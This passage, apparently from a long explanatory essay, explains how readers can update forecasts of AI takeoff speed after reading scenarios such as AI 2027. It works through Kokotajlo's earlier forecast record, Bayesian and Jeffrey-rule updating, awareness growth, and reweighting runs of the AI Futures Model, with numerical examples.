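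Outside feedback tested some parts of the story better than others. Over a hundred people, including Gary Marcus, commented on drafts, though this doesn't imply that they agreed with the story. The AI Futures Project also ran dozens of tabletop exercises, in which players take roles such as governments and companies. Each exercise starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it, so the exercises can't show whether anyone will build one. Most end in superintelligence, but that doesn't measure how fast AI research would go, because nobody does any real research during a four-hour game. The players can reveal how officials and executives might react under pressure, and so whether anyone would halt the research.

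### *What 2026 Looks Like* as a track record

The best reason to give Kokotajlo's testimony extra weight is that he has written a detailed scenario before. He wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, for an event he organised with Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts (announced in *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*). He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued up to 2026. He fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his story.

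The story diverged from events less than he expected. In it, companies spend over $100 million on training single models, and the United States and China fight over chips with export controls. Models learn to write notes to themselves as they work through a problem. By 2025, developers are more excited about letting models run for longer before they answer than about making them bigger. All of this happened, though not always in the year the story gave. "He got it all right," Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten, before listing some exceptions, such as export controls coming in 2022, not 2024, and AI matching people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than in the story.

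Jonny Spicer graded the story's claims about its first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025):

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 35 claims, 19 were right and 7 were wrong, with more mistakes in the later years. These grades are rough, because Spicer spent about an hour on them and mostly used his intuition, and some of the claims are as vague as "The hype is building". He thought the technical predictions did better than those about society. The story's biggest failure was its prediction that AI propaganda would divide the internet into hostile territories, including one where a Christian coalition runs its own email and payment systems.

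One good forecast can greatly raise the probability that a forecaster is skilled and still leave luck as the more likely explanation. Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that 5% of the people who write stories like this are really skilled at it, that a skilled writer has a 30% chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo did, and that anyone else has a 3% chance. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the probability that he is skilled rises from 5% to about 34%. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he felt he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

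The evidence is weaker still on whether writing scenarios is a good way to forecast AI, because that depends on how many people tried. If twenty people wrote stories in 2021 and each had only a 3% chance of doing this well, there is a 46% chance that at least one of them did. If each had a 30% chance, at least one success was almost certain. One success among twenty attempts, with the other results unknown, has a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with 10 for a success in a single attempt.

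AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) has been collecting such stories, partly to reduce bias in how people think about the future. Grading the rest of the collection would help, because people remember successes more readily than failures. *2025 in AI predictions* includes among its failures a forecast that AI would score 75% on a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year. The best score was about 37%.

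Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that anyone who blames him for getting details wrong should produce an equally detailed and more accurate story from that year. This is a fair demand, because a vague story was never at risk of being wrong. But if there are hardly any comparable stories, it is also hard to tell how impressive his success was. When a LessWrong commenter, Thane (2025), asked how speculative the story had seemed to him when he wrote it, Kokotajlo replied that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had thought it seemed about right. Thane thought *AI 2027* was also close to the default expectation in well-informed circles. A good record by Kokotajlo therefore adds little for readers who already know what those circles expect.

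The greater difficulty is that the 2021 story stops before takeoff begins. Kokotajlo meant to continue it, but OpenAI hired him about a year later, which limited what he could say in public, and the sequel never appeared. He told Thane that the prediction in *AI 2027* is inherently harder. The earlier story mostly followed existing trends in AI and worked out their effects on society. *AI 2027* does this for about two years and then has an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo answered "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either" when Collier asked how far his record should make her trust *AI 2027*.

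One of Kokotajlo's mistakes bears on takeoff speed. His story has the chip shortage easing in 2024 as new factories open, but the shortage didn't ease, and most of the factories ran late. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo replied that chip factories were only one case, that he had correctly predicted no widespread self-driving cars, and that he had slightly underestimated how widely people would use AI.

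Even if Collier is right, this would matter less for a takeoff under a year, which would have to run mostly on existing hardware. It matters more for takeoffs of one to three years, because Lifland raised his probability for those partly because he expected AI to automate chip-making. A delay at one set of factories is a reason to re-examine that judgment, but hardly enough to reverse it.

### Learning from facts already known

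A reader who doesn't know or care who wrote *AI 2027* may already know that companies can copy software cheaply, that AI can write code and that experiments use a lot of computing power. After seeing how the scenario puts these facts together, this reader may think a fast takeoff is more likely. That seems reasonable, but it is hard to fit into Bayes's rule. Someone who is already certain of a fact gives it a probability of 100% under every hypothesis, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it can't change their forecast.

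Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Clark Glymour raised it in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) with the example of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity gave the right rate, and physicists have treated this as some of the best evidence for the theory. Yet Bayes's rule seems to imply that a fact already known in 1915 shouldn't have counted as evidence at all.

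In an influential 1983 reply, Daniel Garber argued that Einstein's discovery in 1915 was that his theory implied the orbit. The usual form of Bayesian theory cannot represent such a discovery, because it assumes that a rational person already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. Garber dropped this assumption and let a person be uncertain whether a theory implies an observation. He showed that learning that it does can raise the theory's probability without breaking the rules of probability.

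Garber showed that a theory can gain support when someone discovers that it implies a known fact. His critics object that he didn't show when this should happen or how much support the theory should gain. He also seems to have explained how the discovery supports the theory, rather than how the fact itself does. A student who hears about Einstein's theory and its consequences for Mercury in the same lecture never discovers the connection separately, yet Mercury's orbit still supports the theory for that student.

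Garber's approach is still useful to someone reading a scenario because it identifies what they were uncertain about. They already knew that AI could write code, but not whether this would greatly speed up research when computing power is limited, and they may have no firm view on that until they work through the argument. Finding the argument convincing is then new evidence, which is why it could raise the forecast from 30% to 39% in the earlier example. If the argument could have convinced them but doesn't, they should lower their forecast of a fast takeoff.

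Scenarios need more caution than Einstein's calculation, because he could prove that his theory had the consequence he claimed, whereas the steps in a story only make one another more likely, and the writer picks them. Most stories are written backwards, as *What 2026 looks like* puts it, meaning that the author chooses an ending and arranges events to reach it. If such a story ends in superintelligence, that teaches nothing, because the author chose the ending in advance. If the author works forwards without knowing the ending, reaching superintelligence is at least a little informative. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* forwards and says that it wasn't aiming for any particular ending. But it had placed the intelligence explosion in 2027 from the start, so readers should judge the individual steps and not count the ending as further evidence.

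### Changing a forecast by thinking

I. J. Good, who had written about the intelligence explosion, also thought that probabilities could change through reasoning alone. He called such probabilities "dynamic" and used chess to explain them. Both players can see the whole board, and the position and the rules determine who would win with perfect play. But no human can work this out from most positions, so a player has to estimate the chance of winning. After ten minutes of analysis the estimate may be quite different, although the pieces haven't moved. Good didn't regard this as irrational, because thinking takes time and a sensible player stops before reaching certainty.

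Working through a scenario can change how plausible an outcome seems, even when no new event has occurred. Kokotajlo told Collier that a possibility he has dismissed can come to seem plausible once he works through the steps and finds that each makes sense. It can also come to seem less plausible when he finds plot holes he can't fix. For example, Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write an ending in which the world slowed AI down for longer than two or three months and used the time to make it safe, but they couldn't find political developments that seemed realistic. This was a reason for them to think a long, deliberate slowdown less likely than they had hoped.

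Readers learn less from a scenario than its writers do. *AI 2027* went through many versions, but readers see only the ones that survived. A chess player who spends ten minutes on an attack and ten seconds on the defence will probably overrate the attack, even if every move they considered was a good one. Someone who has followed a fast takeoff month by month, but has only a vague idea of how a slow one would go, risks the same mistake. They should try to write a page or two of the slow story before deciding that the fast one is more plausible. They might sketch how a company with unlimited AI programmers could still spend five years waiting for experiments to finish.

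### Possibilities the reader hadn't considered

A scenario sometimes raises a possibility that the reader had never considered. Economists and philosophers call this "awareness growth". Bayes's rule can't handle it directly, because the rule moves probability between possibilities the reader already has in mind.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for adjusting probabilities when a new possibility appears, which they called "reverse Bayesianism". The old possibilities should give up probability to the new one while keeping the ratios between them the same. The rule is attractive because merely thinking of something new doesn't seem to favour any of the old possibilities over the others.

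Take a reader who holds the starting forecast of 30%, 30% and 40%, and who arrived at these numbers by thinking only about technology. Then they read the scene in *AI 2027* where a committee has to decide whether to keep using a dangerous AI, and realise that people might halt the research for several years. Such a halt always belonged in the row for "longer, or never", but none of the reader's 40% was there because of it. Suppose they now give it a 10% chance. (Karni and Vierø's rule doesn't supply this number, so the reader has to judge it.)

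If a halt is equally likely however fast the technology would have moved, each of the old possibilities should lose a tenth of its probability. The ratios stay at 3 to 3 to 4, as the rule requires. But a halt might well be more likely when AI is improving at a frightening speed. Suppose its chance is 20% if the technology would otherwise have reached superintelligence within a year, 10% if it would have taken one to three years, and 2.5% if it would have taken longer. The overall chance is still 10%, but it now comes mostly from the fast takeoffs:

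| What happens after AC | Before reading | Halt equally likely at any speed | Halt more likely when AI is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in under 1 year | 30% | 27% | 24% |
| Superintelligence in 1 to 3 years | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| Longer or never, for technical reasons | 40% | 36% | 39% |
| People halt the research for years | not considered | 10% | 10% |

In the last column, the first two rows are no longer equal, and it would be a mistake to force them to be. The reader's total for "longer, or never" is the sum of the bottom two rows, 46% under Karni and Vierø's rule and 49% without it.

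The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that the rule fails in general. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner going into a friend's house after claiming to be working late, and suspects an affair. Another friend points out that the two might be planning a surprise party. An affair now seems much less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although the person had already considered both possibilities. A party would explain the visit, which had been the only reason to favour the affair.

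A defender of the rule could say that the person first becomes aware of the new possibility, keeping the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones unchanged, and then reasons about how it relates to them. That may be right, but the final forecast is the same either way, and the reader of *AI 2027* never has to adopt the intermediate probabilities. They do have to work out which of the old possibilities the new one takes its probability from, and whether it offers another explanation for something they had been treating as evidence.

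### Expecting to change one's mind

There is a simple check on all of this. A person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, weighted by how likely they are to end up with each one. If $H$ is a fast takeoff and $E$ is the event that an argument survives the reader's scrutiny, then

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

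A reader who now assigns a probability of 30%, and sees an 80% chance that reading a scenario will raise it to 35%, must also think that it would fall to 10% in the remaining cases, because $0.8 \times 35 + 0.2 \times 10 = 30$. They can consider a small rise likely if they also accept a small chance of a large fall, but they can't rationally expect the probability to rise on average.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a related principle, called "reflection", in 1984. It has well-known exceptions. Someone about to take a drug that will convince them they can fly shouldn't believe now that they can fly, even though they know they will believe it in an hour. The principle applies only where the person expects their later opinion to be a reasonable response to what they have learned.

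A forecast should already reflect any change the reader expects to make to it. This rule is harder to apply when scenarios raise new possibilities, since nobody can list the possibilities they haven't thought of. But readers may still be able to predict which way those possibilities will move their forecast. If every scenario a reader has studied has raised a new way for takeoff to slow down, the next one probably will too, and the reader should give slower takeoffs some extra probability in advance.

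Suppose a man knows that vivid stories always persuade him. He puts the probability of a takeoff lasting under a year at 30%, and he can tell that he will put it at 45% after reading *AI 2027*, however good or bad its reasoning is. His current forecast is inconsistent with the one he expects to hold later. If he really thinks 45% will be the reasonable answer, perhaps because he knows he neglects this subject until someone makes it concrete, he should move to 45% today, and reading the story shouldn't move him any further. If he thinks the increase will come from the story's vividness rather than from evidence, he should plan to discount it.

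Most people in his position would suspect that the story's vividness had swayed them, and he can test whether it swayed him. If he thinks an equally gripping story about a thirty-year takeoff would have lowered his forecast to 15%, then his forecast after reading depends mainly on which story he happened to read. His feeling of being persuaded has a likelihood ratio of 1, because he would have had it whether takeoff was going to be fast or slow.

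He can still learn from *AI 2027* if he decides before reading what would count against it. He might write down that he will lower his forecast if the scenario doesn't explain well how AI could advance quickly despite the shortage of computing power for experiments, and raise it if the explanation is better than he expects. After reading, he can go back to 30% and change it only for what he found on that point.

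## How to recalculate a takeoff distribution

How a reader recalculates the probabilities depends on what they learned from the scenario. If they learned something about takeoff itself, they can update the three rows of the starting distribution directly. If the scenario mainly changed their mind about when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, they also need a view on how that date relates to the takeoff that follows. A computer model that simulates both can handle more detail, but its results depend on its builders' assumptions.

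The starting figures of 30%, 30% and 40% are Lifland's. The other inputs to the worked examples are illustrative unless credited to a forecaster or a model.

### Weighting each length by its likelihood

Suppose a careful attempt produced a coherent one-year path. In other words, a competent team tried to describe, step by step, how AI could get from AC to superintelligence in about a year, and a sceptical reader found no step that seemed impossible. The reader can update on this as follows:

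1. For each row, suppose that takeoff really will take that long, and estimate the chance that such an attempt would have succeeded.
2. Multiply the row's starting probability by that chance.
3. Divide each product by the sum of all three, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

In symbols, if $L_i$ is one of the possible lengths and $E$ is the evidence,

$$P(L_i \mid E) = \frac{P(L_i)\,P(E \mid L_i)}{\sum_j P(L_j)\,P(E \mid L_j)}$$

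Suppose the three chances are 60%, 50% and 40%. The first is well below 100% because a fast takeoff might depend on a discovery that no writer could foresee. The last is well above zero because writers can easily overlook whatever will slow AI down.

| Time from AC to ASI | Before | Chance of a coherent path | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 30% | 60% | 18% | 37% |
| 1 to 3 years | 30% | 50% | 15% | 31% |
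| Longer than 3 years, or never | 40% | 40% | 16% | 33% |

The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding. The chances in the third column don't have to add up to 100%, since each one assumes a different length of takeoff. The products add up to 49%, the chance of success the reader should have given the attempt in advance. If the attempt had failed, the same assumptions would have led to probabilities of 24%, 29% and 47% for the three takeoff lengths.

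The result depends heavily on the three chances, and nobody has measured them:

| What the reader believes | Chances for the three rows | Distribution afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A good team can make almost any speed look coherent | 95%, 93%, 90% | 31%, 30%, 39% |
| An attempt is somewhat more likely to work if takeoff will be short | 60%, 50%, 40% | 37%, 31%, 33% |
| The attempt can't distinguish a one-year takeoff from a two-year one | 60%, 60%, 40% | 35%, 35%, 31% |
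| An attempt usually fails unless takeoff will be short | 60%, 30%, 10% | 58%, 29%, 13% |

The first row of this table is probably closer to the truth than the last. *AI 2027* went through several rewrites and could have gone through more until its story was coherent. Good writers with that much freedom would probably have found a coherent path even if takeoff was going to take ten years, so 10% looks much too low for the last row.

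That bottom row also combines very different futures, and its 40% chance of a coherent path is an average over them. Perhaps half of the row's probability belongs to takeoffs of three to ten years, with a 50% chance of a coherent path, and half to longer or unfinished ones, with a 30% chance. Updating the two halves separately gives the same totals, but the split within the row changes from 20% and 20% to about 20% and 12%. The reader would then need a new average based on that split before using the row with another piece of evidence.

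A reader may finish a scenario thinking that fast takeoffs make more sense than they did before, for reasons they can only partly list. In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl described a method for such cases, which he called "virtual evidence". In his example, a rambling phone call with a neighbour leaves the listener thinking it fairly likely that a burglar alarm went off, but he can't point to the remark that convinced him. Pearl's method lets him update without describing the call, by judging how much more probable a call like that would be if the alarm had sounded than if it hadn't.

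For takeoff, the reader supplies one weight for each row, $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, and uses them in place of the likelihoods:

$$P_{\text{new}}(L_i) = \frac{\lambda_i\,P(L_i)}{\lambda_1 P(L_1) + \lambda_2 P(L_2) + \lambda_3 P(L_3)}$$

Only the ratios between the weights matter, so 6, 5 and 4 give the same answer as 60%, 50% and 40%. People who disagree about takeoff can still agree on the weights. Someone who starts at 5%, 15% and 80% and accepts weights of 6, 5 and 4 ends up at about 7%, 18% and 75%. The weights have to describe the evidence alone. Readers who use their updated opinion after finishing the story as the weights will count their starting opinion twice, because the updated opinion already includes it.

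### Updating through the date of AC

Much of the evidence about AI concerns when AC will arrive. In December 2025 Kokotajlo listed the results that would change his timeline, including test scores, company revenue and how much AI speeds up coding. He didn't expect much evidence about takeoff speed in the following year, and thought that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more. A reader who also expects little direct evidence can still update on takeoff speed indirectly, if they have a view on how it relates to the date of AC.

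The philosopher Richard Jeffrey provided a rule for this in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He was interested in evidence that changes a probability without making anything certain, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight that leaves the observer fairly sure it is green. Let $F$ be a takeoff under one year and $A$ an early AC, which here means one that arrives before 2031. Then Jeffrey's rule is

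$$P_{\text{new}}(F) = P(F \mid A)\,P_{\text{new}}(A) + P(F \mid \text{not } A)\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{not } A)$$

A forecaster first splits the possibilities into early and late AC, because the evidence is about the date of AC. The forecaster then estimates the chance of each takeoff length for an early AC and for a late one, and checks that these estimates, weighted by the current probabilities of early and late AC, reproduce the current forecast. To update the forecast, the forecaster changes the probability of an early AC, keeps the estimates the same, and recalculates the weighted sum.

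In the example below, the reader begins with a 40% chance of an early AC and thinks early ACs tend to bring fast takeoffs. New evidence then raises that chance to 55%.

| Time from AC to ASI | If AC is early | If AC is late | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 45% | 20% | 30% | 34% |
| 1 to 3 years | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Longer than 3 years, or never | 25% | 50% | 40% | 36% |

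The top row works out as $0.40 \times 45 + 0.60 \times 20 = 30$ before the evidence and $0.55 \times 45 + 0.45 \times 20 \approx 34$ after it. A shortcut gives the same answer. The change in the forecast equals the change in the chance of an early AC, times the difference that an early AC makes:

$$0.15 \times (45\% - 20\%) = 3.75 \text{ percentage points}$$

A large change in the timeline produces a fairly small change in the takeoff forecast. Even if the reader became certain of an early AC, the chance of a takeoff lasting less than one year would be only 45%.

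The direction of the change depends on whether the reader associates fast takeoffs with early or late AC, so two people with the same starting forecast can correctly update in opposite directions on the same news. Suppose a reader thinks a takeoff under one year has a 20% chance if AC is early and about a 37% chance if it is late. Their starting forecast is still 30%, but when their chance of an early AC rises to 55%, the forecast falls to about 27.5%.

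### When the conditional estimates change too

Jeffrey's rule assumes that the evidence changes the probability of an early AC but not the estimates for each case, so the 45% and the 20% in the example have to stay the same. The assumption is reasonable if the evidence affects the takeoff forecast only through the date of AC. It fails if the evidence also shows something about what will happen after AC.

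A test of research taste can change both the AC timeline and the takeoff estimates conditional on it. In August 2026 the forecaster Brendan Halstead, who works on the AI Futures Project's model, discussed early results from P-Zero Research. They suggested that Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's models, matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead took this as a reason to expect AC sooner, because if research taste was closer than he had thought, coding ability might be too. But good taste at the time of AC would also make the takeoff faster. A reader who raised the chance of an early AC to 55% in response might also raise the two conditional estimates, perhaps to 55% and 25%. The chance of a takeoff under one year would then be about 42%, compared with 34% from the timeline effect alone.

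Other evidence can make AC look closer without making a fast takeoff much more likely. Test scores had been improving faster since 2024, and Kokotajlo thought the most likely reason was that companies had begun to spend far more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. He didn't think they could keep increasing this spending at the same rate. If AC came early because of a temporary burst of spending, that would be weaker evidence of a strong feedback loop than if it came early because progress was easy. If the reader therefore lowered the 45% to 40%, the final forecast would be 31%, close to the initial forecast.

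Lifland had separate reasons for two adjustments he made to the model's forecasts in December 2025, though they would look inconsistent to someone who applied Jeffrey's rule without this caution. He moved the median date for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, and in the model a later AC tends to mean a slower takeoff, but he raised the chance of a takeoff under one year from 26% to 30%. He thought AC might be delayed by a shortage of training data and by undiscovered flaws in the model. Takeoff might be faster because, after AC, a company with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs less computing power, an option the model leaves out. He thought undiscovered flaws were also a reason to expect a slower takeoff, but that the reasons to expect a faster one were stronger.

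Broad date ranges can also make the recalculation inaccurate. "Before 2031" includes both 2027 and 2030, so if the evidence makes 2027 much more likely within that range, the 45% may no longer be right, even though the underlying relationship hasn't changed. The reader can divide the dates by year, but would then need an estimate for each one. Few people have such detailed opinions, but a simulation can supply the estimates.

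### Filtering simulated histories

The AI Futures Model produces a distribution by running many simulations. Each run samples a value for every uncertain quantity, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves, and calculates how AI would develop given those values. This yields a date for AC and, unless progress stalls, a date for ASI. The probability of a takeoff under one year is the share of runs in which ASI arrives less than a year after AC.

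A forecaster can find out what the model implies if *AI 2027* is right about the date of its superhuman coder (SC) by keeping only the runs in which SC arrives in 2027 and recalculating the takeoff distribution from them. This is Bayesian updating with a likelihood of 1 for the runs that fit and 0 for the others. The AI Futures Project used this method in December 2025 to compare the strength of the feedback loop in early and average runs. It measured that strength with $b$, the ratio between successive doubling times of AI's research speed-up.

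Lifland explained the two quantities behind $b$ on the AXRP podcast. One, $\beta$, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. To make its software ten times as efficient, so that it gets the same performance from a tenth of the computing power, a company has to multiply its total research to date by $10^\beta$. The other, $m$, describes how much the AI researchers benefit from more efficient software. When software becomes ten times as efficient, their research taste improves by a factor of $10^m$, which makes each experiment that much more valuable.

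The median values in the December 2025 model were $\beta = 0.315$ and $m = 0.248$. The calculation of $b$ considers improvements in research taste alone, with no extra computing power and no further gains in coding:

- To double the AIs' research taste, software has to become $2^{1/m}$, or about 16, times as efficient.
- To achieve that, the company has to multiply its accumulated research by $2^{\beta/m}$, or about 2.4.
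- Each doubling therefore takes about 2.4 times as much research as the one before. But the AIs now do research twice as fast, so it takes $2.4/2$, or about 1.2, times as long.

In general,

$$b = \frac{2^{\beta/m}}{2} = 2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, $b$ is below 1 and the doublings get shorter. $b$ approaches the formula's lower limit of 0.5 when new ideas barely get harder to find. Even then, an endless series of doublings would take twice as long as the first doubling alone.

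The $b$ of 0.7 for the forecast published with *AI 2027* summarises two estimates, 0.64 and 0.78, that Kokotajlo and Lifland used at different points. In the December 2025 model, 17% of all runs had a feedback loop at least that strong. Among the runs that reached SC in 2027, 35% did. An SC in 2027 would thus be evidence for a loop this strong, with a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{35/65}{17/83} \approx 2.6$$

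The model connects *AI 2027*'s claims that SC comes early and that a strong feedback loop follows, but only modestly. In about two-thirds of the runs that match the story's date for SC, the feedback loop is weaker than the one in the forecast published with the story.

The result also depends partly on the modellers' assumption that when AI's coding improves quickly, its research taste will tend to improve quickly as well. This is plausible, and other parts of the model also link early SC with a strong loop, but someone who rejects the assumption should expect a gap smaller than the one between 17% and 35%.

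Because computing power also grows in the model, a weak loop doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. According to a reader's summary in the comments on the model's LessWrong announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), many runs without self-accelerating improvements in taste still reach ASI quickly.

Ord's work gives a further reason for caution, because $b$ may change during a takeoff. Economists usually model AI research by assuming that progress depends on a fixed power of AI's current capability. In those models, any growth faster than exponential reaches a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this results from the choice of equation. If capability $A$ grows at a rate of $A \log A$, its growth is faster than exponential but never reaches an asymptote. The time needed to double from $2^n$ to $2^{n+1}$ is then proportional to $\log\frac{n+1}{n}$. Starting from $n = 1$, successive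 doublings take about 0.58, 0.71 and 0.78 times as long as the one before, and the ratio approaches 1. Someone who measured only the first few doublings could mistake this for a loop with a constant $b$ of 0.7 and predict that all further progress would happen within a short, fixed period. ASI is a finite target, so the takeoff might still be fast, but the later stages would take longer than the early ones suggest.

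Filtering becomes less useful as the conditions get more specific. If 5% of 10,000 runs reach SC in 2027, 500 remain, and a 35% share estimated from them has a standard error of about two percentage points. If only 2% of those 500 also match the story's dates for the later milestones, ten runs remain, and the standard error rises to about fifteen points. Selecting runs for having a nine-month takeoff and then reporting that they have fast takeoffs would also be circular. A filter should use only the conditions whose consequences the reader wants to know.

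### Reweighting the runs

Filtering treats the date of SC or AC as certain. A reader who has only shifted some probability between dates should keep all the runs and give some of them more weight than others. The weight for each group of runs is the new probability of its dates divided by the old one:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{AC arrives in this period})}{P_{\text{model}}(\text{AC arrives in this period})}$$

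This is Jeffrey's rule again, except that the runs provide the estimates for each period, so the reader doesn't have to invent them.

Halstead used this method in August 2026. With his settings, the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. He then reweighted all the runs to match his own distribution of AC dates. That distribution was more detailed, but these two dates are enough to show roughly what happened:

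| When AC arrives | Model | Halstead | Weight on each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| 2030 to 2034 | about 20% | 20% | about 1 |
| 2035 or later, or never | about 10% | 20% | about 2 |

Suppose that takeoff takes less than one year in 40% of the runs in the first group, 25% in the second and 10% in the third (these shares are invented). Halstead doubled the probability of a late AC, but this reweighting only lowers the overall chance of a takeoff under one year from 34% to 31%, because most of the weight remains on the early runs.

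Reweighting only redistributes probability among the model's existing runs, and none of them include AIs that design better chips or build more factories. Halstead thought takeoffs of more than five years would be quite unlikely once AI could automate hardware production, so he also changed the takeoff lengths. He measured takeoff from AC to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), the milestone before ASI. For each run, he picked a maximum length at random from four equally likely options: two years, five years, ten years or no maximum. If the simulated takeoff was longer, he shortened it to the maximum.

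He also worried that the model leaves out steps that have to happen one after another. Until that summer, for instance, it hadn't allowed for the time needed to retrain an AI with newly discovered algorithms. There might be more such delays, and they would matter most in the fastest takeoffs. So he gave each run a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff length of six months.

Applying the same limits to the starting distribution of 30%, 30% and 40% would change it to 30%, 40% and 30%, because the two-year maximum would move a quarter of the bottom row's probability into the middle row. The five-year and ten-year maximums would shorten many takeoffs but leave them in the bottom row. The six-month minimum wouldn't change the table, because a six-month takeoff is still under a year. A forecaster who wants to know whether takeoff could be over in six weeks would need to divide the top row further.

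Halstead's limits are judgments about what the model lacks, and another forecaster could defend quite different ones. His forecast also assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who thinks governments might halt the research would need to adjust for that separately.

### Does an early AC mean a fast takeoff?

Both Jeffrey's rule and reweighting depend on how the date of AC relates to the length of takeoff. Lifland thinks early ACs and fast takeoffs go together because both depend on how much capability a given amount of computing power and research produces. He told AXRP that if AC arrived within a year, that would suggest automating coding hadn't taken much extra computing power or algorithmic progress. Getting from AC to superintelligence would then probably take less of both too.

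*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, offers some support. In its model, the two inputs that most delay the automation of AI research are slower automation and a high $\beta$. A high $\beta$ also raises $b$, which makes takeoff slower. So if ideas quickly get harder to find, we should expect takeoff to start later and proceed more slowly.

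The AI Futures Model contains a second link that has little to do with how easy AI progress is. One setting controls whether successive doublings in the length of coding tasks AI can do get easier or harder. The model uses this setting only to work out when AC will arrive, yet a commenter on the LessWrong announcement noticed that a small change to it lengthened the median takeoff from 2.7 years to over four.

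One of the modellers replied by delaying AC in two different ways. Changing that setting so that AC arrived in January 2040 gave ASI in March 2044. Putting the setting back and slowing the current trend in task length instead gave AC in December 2039 and ASI in February 2044. Both takeoffs lasted four years and two months, so the length seemed to depend on when AC arrived, whichever setting had delayed it. The modeller explained this mainly by companies adding computing power more slowly by 2040, which gives a takeoff starting then less help from new chips. They added that the AIs' efficiency at coding when takeoff begins might also play a part.

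Kokotajlo suspects that a late AC would bring an extremely fast takeoff because so much computing power would already exist by then. He also expects that the first methods to reach AC so late would use computing power inefficiently, which would presumably leave the AIs many easy efficiency improvements to find. The modeller's explanation concerns how fast computing power grows during takeoff, while Kokotajlo's concerns how much there is at the start. Both could be right about the facts, so the effect on takeoff speed depends on whether AI research after AC can make good use of a large existing stock or needs the stock to keep growing.

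Some older writing seems to contradict Lifland. The essay *gradual take off implies shorter timelines* argues that, for any given difficulty of building human-level AI, a gradual takeoff means it arrives sooner, because weaker AIs are already useful enough to speed up the research that leads to stronger ones. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, from 2023, includes the same effect. He measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, and his best guess was that AI able to do all of them would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Including the work AIs would do along the way shortened his timelines.

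This argument holds fixed the difficulty of building human-level AI, which nobody knows. In an invented example, if AI is easy to build, it arrives in 2028 after a gradual takeoff or 2030 after a sudden one. If it is hard, it arrives in 2040 after a gradual takeoff or 2045 after a sudden one. Gradual takeoffs bring it sooner in both cases. But suppose that easy and hard are equally likely, and that the chance of a sudden takeoff is 80% if AI is easy to build and 20% if it is hard. Then the average arrival date is 2033 for sudden takeoffs and about 2038 for gradual ones. Someone who learned only that AI was coming early should expect a sudden takeoff, as Lifland would.

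Davidson's takeoff also starts much earlier than AC. Much of the help from weaker AIs comes before AC arrives, so it affects the timeline more than the period from AC to ASI. The essay and Davidson's report therefore give little reason to reverse Lifland's correlation for that period. Kokotajlo's point about stockpiled computing power is a more serious objection to the correlation.

A reader who can't decide between the two views can weight them. In the earlier example, evidence for an early AC raised the chance of a takeoff under one year from 30% to 34% if early ACs bring fast takeoffs, and lowered it to 27.5% if late ones do. Someone who gives Lifland's view a 75% chance and the opposite view 25% should end up at about 32%, and someone who gives each view 50% should end up at about 31%. To justify a larger change, they would need evidence about what happens after AC. Evidence about how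 quickly AI's research taste improves as AI systems get more effective compute may be especially useful, because the length of takeoff in the model is very sensitive to that rate, according to the LessWrong commenter's summary.

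## Keeping probabilities consistent across scenarios and milestones

People who follow AI forecasts form opinions about when AC will arrive, how long takeoff will last, how likely various scenarios are and whether governments will step in. These opinions limit one another. For example, a reader who gives a takeoff under one year a 30% chance can't consistently give 35% to a scenario that includes one. Probabilities that respect all such limits are coherent. Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong, but with incoherent ones the forecaster gets different answers depending on which numbers they start from, so there is no definite way to update the forecast.

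### Why details make a story more convincing

The best-known experiment on the conjunction rule is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They told 142 students about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it. The error was less common among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, but 36% of them still rated the longer description as more probable.

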